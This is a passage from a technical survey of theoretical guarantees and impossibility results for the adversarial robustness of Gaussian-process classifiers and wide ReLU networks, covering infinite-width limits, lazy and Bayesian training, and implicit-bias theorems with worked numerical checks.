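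Smith and colleagues also measured how loose the bound is. For one classifier of the digits 0 and 1, they proved that an attack must change at least three pixels, and then found attacks that changed five. The true minimum is therefore three, four or five, an unusually narrow range for this kind of guarantee. For spam e-mails, however, the method gave no guarantee, since it could not rule out an attack that changes a single coordinate.

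The bound also loosens with more training points, because step 2 uses the worst case for each point separately. Smith and colleagues therefore compress the data into a few representative points. On the 8 × 8 digits, two such points gave a guarantee of three pixels and 78% accuracy, while five gave a guarantee of two pixels and over 90% accuracy. In the journal version, Smith, Grosse and colleagues (2023) explore how to extend the method to other kernels.

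### One perturbed point

Maeshima and Otsuka seek a bound that requires no search over a region and almost no information about the data. The attacked input x is a training example with target 1. Let z be the nearest training example with target −1, at distance h from x. The adversary moves x by a distance r. Let κ(r) be the kernel between two points at distance r, scaled so that κ(0) = 1, and suppose there is no noise.

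1. Discard every training example except x and z.
2. Of all the points at distance r from x, the one on the straight line towards z is closest to z, so it has the lowest posterior mean. There the mean is μ = (κ(r) − κ(h − r))/(1 − κ(h)), and the variance is σ² = 1 − (κ(r)² + κ(h − r)² − 2κ(h)κ(r)κ(h − r))/(1 − κ(h)²).
3. The value of a posterior draw at this point is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The draw gives the wrong label if the value is negative, which has probability Φ(−μ/σ).
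4. Put the other training examples back. More data can never raise the posterior variance. If the mean stays at μ and μ is positive, a smaller σ only makes an error less likely, so Φ(−μ/σ) is an upper bound.

Step 4 requires μ to be positive, so the step must cover less than half the distance to z. The printed theorem states no limit on the step length, although its proof uses one. Step 4 also depends on an explicit assumption that the rest of the training data barely move the mean.

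The paper's example uses the kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²/50) and a step of length 10. The kernel has a length scale of 5, so the step covers two length scales, and κ(10) = exp(−2) ≈ 0.135.

| Distance h from x to z | μ | σ | Φ(−μ/σ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.500 |
| 22 | 0.08 | 0.99 | 0.468 |
| 25 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 0.450 |
| Very large | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.446 |

When z is far away, the values in the last row come from x alone. The mean has fallen from 1 at x to 0.14, and the standard deviation has risen from 0 to 0.99. Without any data they would be 0 and 1, so the label of x has almost no effect on the posterior there, and a draw is nearly as likely to be negative as positive. A step of the same length in any other direction, including random noise, would have the same effect. The averaged classifier still gives the correct label there, because the mean is positive.

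The upper bound of 0.446 is also nearly uninformative, because wherever the mean has the correct sign, the chance that a draw gets the label wrong is already below 1/2.

The bound also depends on the scale of the kernel. Multiplying the kernel by 0.01 leaves the mean unchanged, so the averaged classifier assigns the same labels, but it divides the standard deviation by 10, which lowers the bound from 0.45 to 0.09.

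### The rest of the training data

The assumption about the mean is strong, because many distant examples can together outweigh a single near one. Suppose that x and 150 examples of the other class all lie at distance 22 from one another, which is easy to arrange in high dimension. With the same kernel and a step of 10 towards one of the 150, the two-point formula gives a supposed bound of 0.468. The other 149 examples each lower the mean by only about 0.0007, but together they make it negative. The true probability of a wrong label is about 0.51, which exceeds the supposed bound.

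Maeshima and Otsuka tested their bound on ten classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 500 images per class. For each of the 90 ordered pairs of classes, they moved images of the first class a distance of 10 towards the nearest image of the second, and between 98.98% and 99.99% of the perturbed points were within the bound.

The assumption seems to hold approximately for these images, since the figure would be 100% if it held exactly. How demanding this test is depends on how far apart the images are. For 224 × 224 colour images with pixel values between 0 and 1, a difference of 0.1 per pixel puts two images 39 apart, almost eight length scales. At such distances x determines both the bound and the true probability, and the two agree whatever the other images contain.

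The paper's numbers don't fit its stated setting either. Its table of bounds gives 0.3216 for the kernel in the example, but with a step of 10 the formula cannot give less than 0.446. A step of about 6.6 would produce the printed value. Kernels of this type are often written with an extra factor of 2 in the denominator, but that would give 0.346, so a different convention does not explain the gap. Under the stated kernel and step, an isolated image would violate a bound of 0.3216. The high success rates therefore probably come from some other setting, so they are hard to interpret.

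### From one point to a ball

Even a correct value of Φ(−μ/σ) applies only to a point that the adversary picks before the function is drawn, not to one chosen after seeing it. Cardelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with ten independent values, each safe with probability 85%. The probability that all ten are safe is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%.

The Gaussian process in the example behaves in the same way. Suppose x is the only training example near enough to matter, and ten steps of length 10 start from x at right angles to each other. The ends of any two steps are √200 apart, so the posterior covariance between the process's values there is exp(−200/50) − exp(−100/50)² = 0. The ten values are therefore independent. Each has the wrong sign with probability 0.446, so the chance that at least one does is 99.7%.

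For short steps the difference is far greater. With d = 3,072, each coordinate of the gradient of a posterior draw at x has variance 1/25, so the gradient has length about 11. The draw equals 1 at x, and a step of about 0.09 against the gradient lowers it to zero. So nearly every draw has an adversarial example within 0.1 of x. If the adversary instead fixes one point 0.1 from x in advance, the probability of a wrong label there is about 10⁻⁵⁴⁵.

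The averaged classifier has no adversarial example here at any distance because its mean, κ(‖y − x‖₂), is positive everywhere. With the same data and kernel, the adversarial distance can therefore be 0.09 for a typical draw and infinite for the average over draws, while the error probability at a chosen nearby point is vanishingly small.

Maeshima and Otsuka moved each image along a single line and ran no optimised attack, so their experiment does not test whether another point at the same distance would do more damage. Arce and colleagues (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, have since designed gradient-based attacks to search for such points. These attacks target either a particular prediction or the whole distribution of predictions.

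## From the infinite-width limit to finite, Bayesian and lazily trained networks

The bounds for Gaussian processes apply to a real network only to the extent that the network behaves like a Gaussian process. Before training, this depends on the network's width. After training, it also depends on the training method and the training labels.

### Convergence of whole functions

Whether some point in a ball has a different label depends on the network's outputs at infinitely many inputs. De Palma and colleagues connect random networks to Gaussian processes with a theorem by Yang (2019) about the outputs at finitely many inputs, and Matthews and colleagues proved convergence for any countable set of inputs. Neither result is enough to cover the whole ball. Suppose that each network's output equals the Gaussian process plus a spike at a random place in the ball, deep enough to change the sign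 there, and that the spike gets narrower as the width m grows. The chance that the spike touches any of a fixed finite set of inputs tends to zero, so the outputs at those inputs converge to the Gaussian process. Yet every network in the sequence has an adversarial example in the ball. The same example works for a countable set, because convergence there only means convergence on each of its finite subsets.

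*Large-width functional asymptotics for deep Gaussian neural networks* (Bracale, Favaro and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about the maximum of a network over an interval. It therefore proves convergence in function space, meaning that the average of h(f) converges for every bounded quantity h that depends continuously on the whole function f. Such a proof needs both convergence at finitely many inputs and tightness, which rules out ever-narrower spikes.

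Hanin proves tightness in *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes* by showing that, with probability arbitrarily close to 1, the network's slope on a bounded region stays below a constant that does not depend on the widths. Bracale and colleagues instead bound the average of |f(x) − f(y)|^a by a constant times ‖x − y‖^(d+b) for some b > 0, where d is the input dimension. Since f(x) − f(y) is typically proportional to ‖x − y‖, the exponent a must exceed d. For a CIFAR-10 image, the proof uses moments of order above 3,072.

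Function-space convergence is enough to extend the robustness guarantee to wide finite networks. If a sequence of functions converges uniformly on a closed ball and each has a zero there, the limit has one too. So as the width m grows, the probability that the network has a zero in the ball cannot stay above the Gaussian process's probability by any fixed amount. For each d, each fixed depth and each r within De Palma and colleagues' bound, the probability that a sufficiently wide fully connected ReLU network changes label within r of x is therefore at most slightly more than δ. Both function-space theorems concern fully connected networks, so they don't extend the guarantee for convolutional networks to finite width.

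Hanin's theorem also holds for non-Gaussian weights with mean zero, the right variance and finite higher moments. The limit is still a Gaussian process, but its kernel depends on the distribution of the first layer's weights, because d stays fixed and so the inputs to the first hidden layer need not become Gaussian. De Palma and colleagues checked their kernel conditions for Gaussian weights only.

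### How wide is wide enough

Neither function-space theorem gives a convergence rate, but *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence* compiles the known ones. Basteri and Trevisan (2024) compare a network with its limit at a fixed set of inputs, while Favaro and colleagues (2025) and Balasubramanian and colleagues (2023) compare whole functions. The paper also proves a new theorem of the second kind for networks with one hidden layer. The results measure error in different ways, so only their dependence on width is comparable.

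| Result | Inputs | Activation | Error bound shrinks like | Increase in width that halves the bound, d = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basteri and Trevisan | Finite set | Lipschitz | m^(−1/2) | 4 times |
| Favaro and colleagues | Ball | Smooth | m^(−1/8) | 256 times |
| Balasubramanian and colleagues, one hidden layer | Sphere | Lipschitz | Slightly slower than m^(−1/(8d−2)) | About 10^7,400 times |
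| *Lifting* | Any bounded closed set | Polynomial | m^(−1/2) | 4 times |

The constant in the rate for a finite set grows with the number of inputs n. For polynomial activations, *Lifting* shows that the bound is of order √(n/m), so the width m has to exceed n. Covering a Euclidean ball with balls of half its radius takes at least 2ᵈ of them, or about 10^925 for d = 3,072. By this bound, checking the network on a grid fine enough to represent the ball would require a width of more than about 10^925.

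A bound on the largest difference between the two functions avoids the grid and can be converted into a failure probability. Suppose the outputs are scaled so that the Gaussian process G has variance 1 at x, and that f and G can be drawn jointly so that the mean square of their largest difference over the ball is at most C²/m.

1. If f has a zero in the ball, then either |G| falls to t or below somewhere in the ball, or f and G differ by more than t somewhere.
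2. Requiring |G| to stay above t instead of 0 adds about 0.8t to the failure probability in De Palma and colleagues' proof, for a small ball.
3. By Chebyshev's inequality, f and G differ by more than t somewhere with probability at most C²/(mt²).

With the best choice of t, the total cost of finite width is 1% when m is about 4.3 million times C².

In *Lifting*, C contains the factor (k + 1)ᵈ for a polynomial activation of degree k. For a quadratic activation and d = 3,072, the required width is above 10^2,900, even if every other constant equals 1. One of those constants is the inverse square root of an eigenvalue bound, which *Lifting* proves is positive but does not quantify.

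This exponential growth comes from the proof, which requires two functions to agree everywhere in a ball, a much stronger condition than is necessary to bound the adversarial distance. For the activation σ(t) = t, which has degree 1 and a factor of 2ᵈ, the network is f(x) = b·x, where b is a Gaussian vector multiplied by the length of the output weight vector. That length doesn't affect the label, so the adversarial distance has exactly the same distribution at every width as in the limit. The ReLU isn't so simple, but Dirksen and colleagues' Lipschitz bound for finite networks requires a width only proportional to d for a fixed depth, and De Palma and colleagues saw the predicted scaling in networks with 32 to 128 channels.

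### Exact Bayesian training

De Palma and colleagues extend their guarantee to Bayesian training without any new calculation. They assume that the true labels come from a function g drawn from the same prior as the random network.

1. Draw g from the prior and evaluate it at the training inputs to get the labels t.
2. Draw the trained classifier f from the posterior given t. The posterior is the conditional distribution of g given t, so f and g have the same distribution once t is known.
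3. Average over t. Averaging the conditional distribution of g over all possible labels gives back the distribution of g, which is the prior. The classifier f therefore has the prior distribution too.

If a random network has an adversarial example within r of x with probability at most δ, then the trained classifier also has one with probability at most δ, on average over the labels. The argument holds for any set of training inputs, of any size, and also applies to results showing that adversarial examples exist. It does not require Gaussianity or infinite width. It also allows noisy labels, provided that the posterior is computed with the correct noise distribution.

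The guarantee depends on averaging over labels. By Markov's inequality, if δ = 1%, labellings with a total prior probability of at least 90% each lead to a posterior failure probability of at most 10%, but the real labelling might be among the exceptions. For a particular labelling with prior probability q, the averaging argument bounds the failure probability only by δ/q. There are 2^N ways to label N inputs with two classes, so for the 60,000 training images of MNIST, q averages about 10^−18,062 across labellings. The guaranteed radius is proportional to δ, so it would have to shrink by a similar factor to make δ/q small.

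A fixed labelling can also make the conclusion false. For example, the random linear classifier with d = 3,072 and ‖x‖₂ = √d could be trained on x and on a second input of the same norm, 0.1 away, with the opposite label. Every posterior draw then has a boundary between the two inputs, so the adversarial distance of x is at most 0.1. Under the prior, two such inputs get opposite labels with a probability of about 0.06%, so this case barely affects the average. De Palma and colleagues likewise note that training on very close inputs with different labels would break their guarantee.

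Other targets have the opposite effect. Suppose the targets are the exact values of u·y at 3,072 linearly independent inputs y, where u is the unit vector parallel to x. The posterior then contains only the function u·y, and the adversarial distance of x is √d, or about 55, compared with a median of 0.67 under the prior.

### The neural tangent kernel

Networks are usually trained by gradient descent, not by drawing from a posterior. In lazy training, the weights move so little that the network behaves like its linearisation at the start. The neural tangent kernel describes this linearisation. It is

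Θ(x, y) = the inner product of the gradients of f(x) and f(y) with respect to the weights.

A small weight change that raises the output at y also raises the output at x in proportion to Θ(x, y). Suppose that gradient descent with very small steps minimises the squared error on N training examples. The output at x then changes at a rate of

−(1/N)·Θ(x)ᵀ(current outputs at the training inputs − t),

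where Θ(x) is the vector of kernel values between x and the training inputs. As the width grows, Θ stops depending on the random weights and stays fixed during training, so this equation becomes linear and has an explicit solution. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, state that for deep ReLU networks of sufficient width, the network and the solution differ by at most order m^(−1/12)·√(ln m), at all training times and all inputs in a bounded region. This bound is uniform over inputs, as adversarial questions require, but halving it takes more than 4,096 times the width.

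Write Θ_N for the matrix of kernel values among the training inputs, f₀ for the random function at the start, and q(x) = Θ_N⁻¹Θ(x). After training to convergence, the output is

f(x) = f₀(x) + q(x)ᵀ(t − f₀ at the training inputs).

In the infinite-width limit, f₀ is a Gaussian process with kernel K, and therefore f is too. With k(x) and K_N defined as for the posterior, it has

mean at x: q(x)ᵀt

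covariance between x and y: K(x, y) − q(x)ᵀk(y) − k(x)ᵀq(y) + q(x)ᵀK_N q(y).

If only the output weights are trained, Θ is proportional to K, and these formulas reduce to the noise-free Bayesian posterior. In general they don't, and the averaging argument fails even for labels drawn from the prior. For example, suppose a network has one hidden ReLU layer, no biases and the weight scaling of Hou and colleagues, and both layers are trained on a single input at a right angle to x. Averaging over labels from the prior then gives f(x) a variance about 5% below its prior variance.

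De Palma and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply with Θ simply put in place of K, either. For this network and two inputs of equal norm at an angle θ, Θ is proportional to

sin θ + 2(π − θ) cos θ.

For small θ, Θ decreases linearly with θ, while K decreases quadratically. The kernel distance of Θ therefore scales as √θ, which violates the requirement that it be at most proportional to the distance between the inputs.

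A lazily trained network also keeps much of its starting function. Suppose a ReLU network with one hidden layer is trained on a single input x with target 1, where d = 3,072 and ‖x‖₂ = √d. Training shifts f by almost the same amount at every point near x, so it sets f(x) to 1 but hardly changes the gradient, whose length is about 0.71. The adversarial distance is then about 1.4. Hou and colleagues start from two copies of a network with the same weights and take a scaled difference of their outputs, so that f₀ is zero. The trained function is then a positive multiple of Θ(x, y), which is positive whenever y is within 90° of x, so the boundary is no closer than the origin, which is 55 away. The data and the kernel are the same in both cases, so the short distance in the first case comes entirely from the random starting function.

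### One gradient step after lazy training

Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, proved that adversarial examples exist for lazily trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer of m units. They draw the hidden weights from a standard normal distribution, fix each output weight at random to 1/√m or −1/√m, and scale the d-dimensional inputs to norm 1. They call a network lazy if the weight vector of every hidden unit lies within C₀/√m of its starting value, for a constant C₀. For a fixed input x, with high probability over the starting weights, a gradient step of length of order 1/√d changes the label in every lazy network.

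The theorem applies after training because it covers every set of weights in the region at once. The final weights depend on the starting weights, so a result that held with high probability for each set of final weights separately might fail for the set that training produces. The theorem holds for any weights in the region, whichever algorithm produced them, so it also covers adversarial training.

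The proof starts from Bubeck and colleagues' bounds for random weights and limits how far lazy training can change them.

- **Output.** Each of the m units can change the output by at most C₀/m, so the total change is at most C₀.
- **Gradient at x.** With high probability, at most C₀√m units, plus a term of order √m, can switch on or off at x. They are a vanishing fraction of the m units. The gradient's length therefore stays above √d/4 when d and m are large.
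- **Gradient near x.** A similar count limits the units that can switch when both the weights and the input move.

If a step changes the network's label, the network is wrong at one end of the step. Wang and colleagues therefore conclude from the theorem that, for any distribution of inputs on the sphere, every lazy network has a robust error of at least 90%, again with high probability over the starting weights.

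The width must be between d^2.4 and a constant times exp(d^0.24). If that constant is 1, no width qualifies until d reaches about 3 million. The distance bound is also large at ordinary sizes. For d = 784, C₀ = 10 and a failure probability of 1%, the paper's bounds on the output and the gradient give a ratio of about 2.1, which is about twice the norm of the input.

The evidence at smaller sizes comes from experiments on MNIST zeros and ones, scaled down to as few as 25 pixels. Wang and colleagues trained networks with 1,000 to 100,000 hidden units and stopped training if any unit left the lazy region. Every network had a test error below 1%. Relative to the input norm, the shortest gradient step that changed the label shrank roughly like 1/√d and grew with C₀.

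In a second experiment, they trained networks on adversarial examples and moved the weights back into the lazy region after each step. With 1,000 hidden units and C₀ = 10, accuracy under attack dropped sharply to zero once the perturbation exceeded about 5/√d, which is 18% of the input's norm for d = 784. They then fixed the perturbation at 20% of the norm and varied how far the weights could move. Accuracy under attack was zero when this limit was small, but once it passed about 25/√m, adversarial training produced networks that resisted the attack completely.

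Wang and colleagues take this to suggest that robustness may require leaving the lazy regime. But the threshold also scales like 1/√m, so a network just beyond it is still lazy by their definition, with C₀ slightly above 25. The theorem allows for this, because the perturbation it requires grows with C₀. With 1,000 hidden units, the threshold is about 0.8 and a starting weight vector has a length of about 28, so moving each weight vector by less than 3% of its length was enough for robustness on this easy task. The result shows that robustness depends strongly on C₀, but not that robust networks must stop behaving like their linearisation.

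Gao and colleagues (2019) proved that adversarial training of wide networks reaches nearly the lowest robust training error available close to the starting weights, and they assumed that robust weights exist there. Wang and colleagues argue from their theorem that this assumption may be false, though the two papers use somewhat different networks. Neither Wang and colleagues' theorem nor their experiments cover the mirrored start of Hou and colleagues, which makes the weights of different units dependent.

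### Noisy labels and early stopping

Hou and colleagues study how adversarial risk changes as lazy training continues, for regression with noisy targets. Adversarial risk is the largest squared difference between the true value at x and the network's output at any point within distance r of x, averaged over x. The dimension d stays fixed while the number of training examples N grows.

Suppose that the true function has smoothness s > d/2, which roughly means that it has s square-integrable derivatives. If training stops at time N^((d+1)/(2s+d)), the adversarial risk is at most of order

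N^(−2s/(2s+d)) + r^(2 min(1, s)).

No method can achieve a better rate over all functions of this smoothness. The first term is the usual error in learning from N noisy examples. The second arises because the true function changes within distance r.

If training continues until the network fits every noisy target exactly, the risk is instead at least of order ln(Nrᵈ), once Nrᵈ is large. This is because about Nrᵈ training inputs lie within r of x, and at each of them the output equals the true value plus noise. An adversary can move x to the training input with the largest noise, and the largest square among n independent normal variables grows like 2 ln n. The argument applies to any method that fits Gaussian noise exactly, even one with a specially designed "spiky" kernel whose ordinary error tends to zero despite fitting the noise.

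The lower bound requires many training inputs within r of a typical x, which is unrealistic for images. With d = 10 and r = 0.1, Nrᵈ exceeds 1 only when N is above ten billion. The experiments used synthetic data in one and five dimensions and a diabetes data set with ten variables. Adversarial risk first fell and then rose with training time, steeply in one dimension but levelling off in the others. Hou and colleagues leave open the case where d grows with N, which the 1/√d scaling concerns.

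According to Hou and colleagues' summary, Fu and Wang (2025) showed that even adversarial training eventually reduces robustness if it is prolonged in the lazy regime.

### Labels that look typical

De Palma and colleagues conjecture that their guarantee extends to networks trained by gradient descent if the training labels look "typical" under the distribution that the random network generates. They reason that wide networks trained this way behave like Gaussian processes fitted to data, and that the averaging argument already covers Bayesian training on labels drawn from the prior.

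For exact Bayesian training, Markov's inequality proves a version of this in which "typical" means outside a set of labellings with small prior probability. But that set depends on x, and it is hard to check whether a real labelling belongs to it. For numerical targets, tᵀK_N⁻¹t provides a more practical test. Under a noise-free prior it has mean N and standard deviation √(2N), so for 60,000 examples it should be within a few hundred of 60,000. The test easily detects the pair of inputs 0.1 apart with targets 1 and −1, which has a value of about 1.2 million instead of the expected 2.

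A given input can still be unsafe when the labels pass the test. If a linear classifier is trained on 3,072 exact values of u·y, where u is any unit vector, tᵀK_N⁻¹t is exactly 3,072, which is as typical as possible. The adversarial distance of x is 55 if u is parallel to x, but x lies on the decision boundary if u is perpendicular to it. A guarantee based on typical labels therefore has to allow exceptional inputs or include x in the definition of typical. For gradient descent, it also has to account for the difference between Θ and K.

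Feature learning, in which the hidden layers change substantially, violates a different assumption in each of these arguments. The convergence theorems assume independent random weights, but training makes the weights depend on one another and on the data. The lazy-training formulas assume that Θ stays fixed, but feature learning changes it. Wang and colleagues' theorem covers only small weight changes, or larger ones that amount to rescaling all of a lazy network's hidden weights by a common factor.

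The averaging argument still holds for a finite-width network drawn from the posterior, if the labels were generated by a network drawn from the prior. The posterior draw can have hidden layers adapted to the labels, but its distribution averaged over those labels is still the prior. However, a network trained by gradient descent is not generally a posterior draw, and the labels on photographs were not generated by a random network.

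## Theorems about networks that gradient descent has trained

Many sets of weights fit the same training data, and a training method tends to reach some of them rather than others, which is called its implicit bias. For networks with one hidden layer and a few simple kinds of data, researchers understand this bias well enough to prove whether the trained network has adversarial examples, even when training has changed the hidden layer substantially.

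### A margin in weight space

Let f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x + bₘ) be a ReLU network, and let the labels yᵢ be 1 or −1. Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Lyu and Li (2019) and Ji and Telgarsky (2020) worked out where it leads when it minimises the logistic loss or the exponential loss, which is the sum of exp(−yᵢf(xᵢ)) over the training examples.

1. Once the network labels every training example correctly, scaling up all the weights reduces the loss further. The weights therefore grow without limit and the loss tends to zero.
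2. The examples with the smallest value of yᵢf(xᵢ) soon dominate the gradient, because the loss on the others is exponentially smaller.
3. The direction of the weight vector settles down. The limit, suitably scaled, satisfies the first-order optimality (KKT) conditions of the problem of minimising the sum of all squared weights and biases, subject to yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every example.

The limit need not solve this problem, or even be a local minimum. But the conditions imply that each hidden weight vector wⱼ is a weighted sum of the training inputs that activate unit j and lie "on the margin", meaning that yᵢf(xᵢ) = 1.

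For a linear classifier, solving the problem is the same as maximising the distance from the boundary to the nearest training input. This need not be true for a network, because the problem limits the size of the weights, and a network with small weights can still have a boundary close to the training inputs.

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves this for nearly orthogonal training inputs. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to clustered data and to test inputs. The argument in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) works at any stage of training, so it does not need the limit. In the table, inputs have norm about √d, distances are in ℓ2 and omit constant factors, and each label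 covers a fixed share of the examples or clusters.

| Theorem | Data | Training examples N | Perturbation that changes the label | Robust network for the same data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vardi and colleagues | Inner products between inputs at most B in absolute value | At most (d + 1)/(3(B + 1)) | √(d/N), at every training input | Yes, distance of order √d |
| Frei and colleagues | k Gaussian clusters with nearly orthogonal means | At least k ln²d | √(d/k), at nearly every test input | Yes, distance of order √d |
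| Melamed and colleagues | Any inputs in a subspace of dimension d − q | Any number | \|f(x)\|·√(d/q), at inputs in the subspace that activate enough units | Yes, against perturbations at right angles to the subspace |

### Averaging the examples

Vardi and colleagues illustrate the conflict with d training inputs, each with a single nonzero coordinate equal to √d. Half are labeled 1 and half −1. They compare two networks that both output exactly 1 or −1 on the training inputs. The comparison below adds a third network, with one hidden unit per label whose weight vector is the sum of that label's inputs divided by d. The sums of squares are for d = 3,072 and are the smallest achievable by rescaling the two layers against each other.

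| Network | Hidden units | Sum of squared weights and biases | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per example, with a negative bias | 3,072 | 6,148 | 27.7 |
| One unit per example, no biases | 3,072 | 111 | 1.41 |
| One unit per label, no biases | 2 | 2.8 | 1.00 |

The negative biases in the first network keep each unit inactive unless the input is close to that unit's example, so a small perturbation affects only one unit. But these biases are large compared with the weights, and minimising the sum of squares discourages them. Without them, each training input is exactly at the threshold of every other example's unit, so an adversary can switch on 1,536 units of the opposite label by changing each coordinate very slightly. Merging each label's units shrinks the weights further and makes the network slightly easier to attack.

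Vardi and colleagues' theorem covers every network that satisfies the KKT conditions, whatever its width or starting weights. The perturbation is a multiple of the sum of all yᵢxᵢ, subtracted from inputs with label 1 and added to the others.

1. Every training example is on the margin, so f starts at exactly 1.
2. The step lowers, or at least doesn't raise, the input to every unit with a positive output weight. This follows because each such unit's weight vector is a sum of nearly orthogonal training inputs, with signs that match those in the perturbation.
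3. The first part of the step raises every unit with a negative output weight to its threshold, if it was below. The rest of the step then raises these units enough to lower f by at least 2, to −1 or less.

For random data with d = 3,072, the theorem typically allows only about eight training examples, because the inner products of the inputs have a standard deviation of about 55. For exactly orthogonal inputs it allows 1,024. A corollary applies the limit on N only to the examples on the margin, but this helps little if most examples are on the margin, as they were in the experiments. Vardi and colleagues trained networks on up to d^1.5 random inputs with random labels, for d between 100 and 1,000, until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰. At least 92% of the examples ended within 10% of the smallest margin. A single perturbation direction changed the labels of all these examples at a length well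 below √d, and varying the width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference. The effect therefore occurs at sample sizes well beyond those the theorem covers, at least for random labels and extremely long training.

Frei and colleagues replace single inputs with clusters, which removes the upper limit on N for practical purposes. The trained network classifies nearly all test inputs correctly, but adding a single vector changes the label of nearly all of them. This vector is proportional to the sum of the cluster means, each multiplied by its label. Only its sign depends on the test input, and it is the same whichever of the possible limits gradient flow reached. A robust network again uses one unit with a negative bias per cluster, and for large d no perturbation shorter than √d/8 changes the label it gives a typical input.

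In both theorems the relative distance depends on the number of things the network averages, not directly on the dimension. It is of order 1/√k for k clusters, and approaches 1/√d only if k is nearly proportional to d. For a CIFAR-10 image (d = 3,072), the hypotheses leave little room for a gap between the distance to the boundary and half the distance between clusters. They allow at most nine clusters if the clusters are tight, with points about 1 from the mean. A linear classifier that averages nine orthogonal means has a boundary about 18 from a typical input, a third of the input's norm, while half the distance between two clusters is 39. If the clusters are as wide as their means are long, the hypotheses allow two clusters only once d reaches about 1.4 million.

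*Feature Averaging* (2024) describes the trained network more exactly. It assumes orthogonal clusters, fixed output weights, and conditions on the starting weights and step size. Under these assumptions, it proves that the network trained by gradient descent approaches a scaled copy of a network that averages the cluster directions of each label, uniformly over all inputs of norm √d. Min and Vidal had conjectured this result.

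### Directions that the data never reach

Melamed and colleagues start from the random ReLU network of Bubeck and colleagues and keep its output weights fixed at ±1/√m. They train the hidden weights on the logistic loss, using gradient descent or stochastic gradient descent. The training inputs can be any points in a subspace S of dimension d − q.

1. The gradient of the loss with respect to wᵢ is a sum of multiples of training inputs, so it lies in S. Let uᵢ be the part of wᵢ at right angles to S. Training never changes uᵢ.
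2. For an input x in S, the product wᵢ·x doesn't involve uᵢ. The vectors uᵢ therefore have no influence on the rest of training or on which units are active at x. Given everything else about the trained network, they are still independent Gaussian vectors.
3. The part of ∇f(x) at right angles to S is the sum of aᵢuᵢ over the active units. If half of the units are active, its typical length is √(q/(2d)). With probability at least 1 − exp(−q/16) over the starting weights, it is at least 71% of its typical length.

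So training leaves the network random in every direction that the data don't reach. Melamed and colleagues computed principal components to estimate how many such directions image data have. In CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 components contain 95% of the variance, and in MNIST 153 of 784 do. If CIFAR-10 images lay exactly in those 216 dimensions, the untrained part of the gradient would have a typical length of 0.68, compared with 0.71 for the whole gradient of a random network. But the remaining 5% of the variance lies in the other directions, so training does change the network there, though only weakly.

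Training data can also lie exactly in a lower-dimensional subspace. If a pixel is black in every training image, gradient descent never changes its weights. Any N training inputs span at most N dimensions, so training on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images leaves the weights unchanged in at least 2,072 of the 3,072 input dimensions. The conclusion then holds at the training inputs, but a new image would generally lie partly outside their span.

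Melamed and colleagues base the step on the sum of aᵢuᵢ over all units, active or not, instead of on the gradient, because units may switch on or off along the way. This sum is the untrained part of the direction that works for every input in Bubeck and colleagues' random networks. Suppose f(x) is positive and the step goes against this sum.

1. The product of uᵢ with the sum consists of aᵢ‖uᵢ‖², which has the sign of aᵢ, and a random term from the other units. If q is large enough compared with m, the first part wins for every unit at once.
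2. The step then lowers the input to every unit with a positive output weight, so none of them can raise f.
3. It raises the input to every unit with a negative output weight. Those already active at x lower f in proportion to the step, and a long enough step makes f negative.

Only the length and sign of the step depend on x. If a fixed share of the units is active for each sign of output weight, the length is at most a constant times |f(x)|√(d/q).

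The condition in step 1 is q ≥ 32(m − 1) ln(m²d). For d = 3,072 and q = 2,856, the network can therefore have at most eight hidden units. If a quarter of them help to lower f, the length bound is about 47|f(x)|, which is close to the norm of the input when |f(x)| is 1. Melamed and colleagues call the condition a technical limitation of the proof. If the network is nearly linear over the step, the true distance in these directions is about |f(x)|/0.68, or 1.5|f(x)|.

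There is also a lower bound on the length of a step that changes the label. A step v at right angles to S changes f by at most the sum of |uᵢ·v|/√m, which is no larger than ‖Uv‖₂, where U is the matrix with rows uᵢ. U is Gaussian and untrained, so its largest singular value is about (√m + √q)/√d. With 1,000 hidden units, no step at right angles to S shorter than about 0.65|f(x)| changes the label of any point x in S.

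Both estimates are proportional to |f(x)|, which grows during training. When f(x) reaches 3 with the correct sign, the logistic loss on that example is about 0.05 and the estimated distance to the boundary is 4.4, or 8% of the input's norm, compared with a median of about 1.2% at random initialization. Fitting the data therefore pushes the boundary away in the untrained directions, but slowly, because each additional unit of output takes roughly e times as long as the last. In the limit of infinite training, the vectors uᵢ are negligible compared with the rest of the weights. This agrees with the KKT conditions, under which every weight vector is a sum of training inputs. The adversarial perturbations of Vardi and colleagues lie in the span of the data, while those of Melamed and colleagues are orthogonal to it.

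### Smaller starting weights and weight decay

The data don't affect uᵢ, so whoever trains the network can control its size. Starting the hidden weights with a smaller standard deviation β, instead of the usual 1/√d, shrinks the untrained part of the gradient in proportion. Melamed and colleagues show that β = 1/(√2·d) brings this part below 1/√d with high probability. For d = 3,072, that means starting weights about 78 times smaller than usual.

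They state this result only for the gradient at x, but the matrix argument above turns it into a robustness guarantee. With the smaller β, 1,000 hidden units and |f(x)| = 1, a perturbation at right angles to S must be at least about 51 long to change the label, compared with the input's norm of 55. The table lists a robust network for this case because setting every uᵢ to zero would remove this vulnerability without changing f at any input in S.

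Weight decay, which adds a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to the training loss, has the same effect gradually. With step size η, each training step multiplies uᵢ by 1 − ηλ, while the gradient from the data offsets the decay in the rest of the weights. After T steps, the untrained part of the gradient is (1 − ηλ)^T times its initial size. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, shrinking it by a factor of 78 takes about 87,000 steps.

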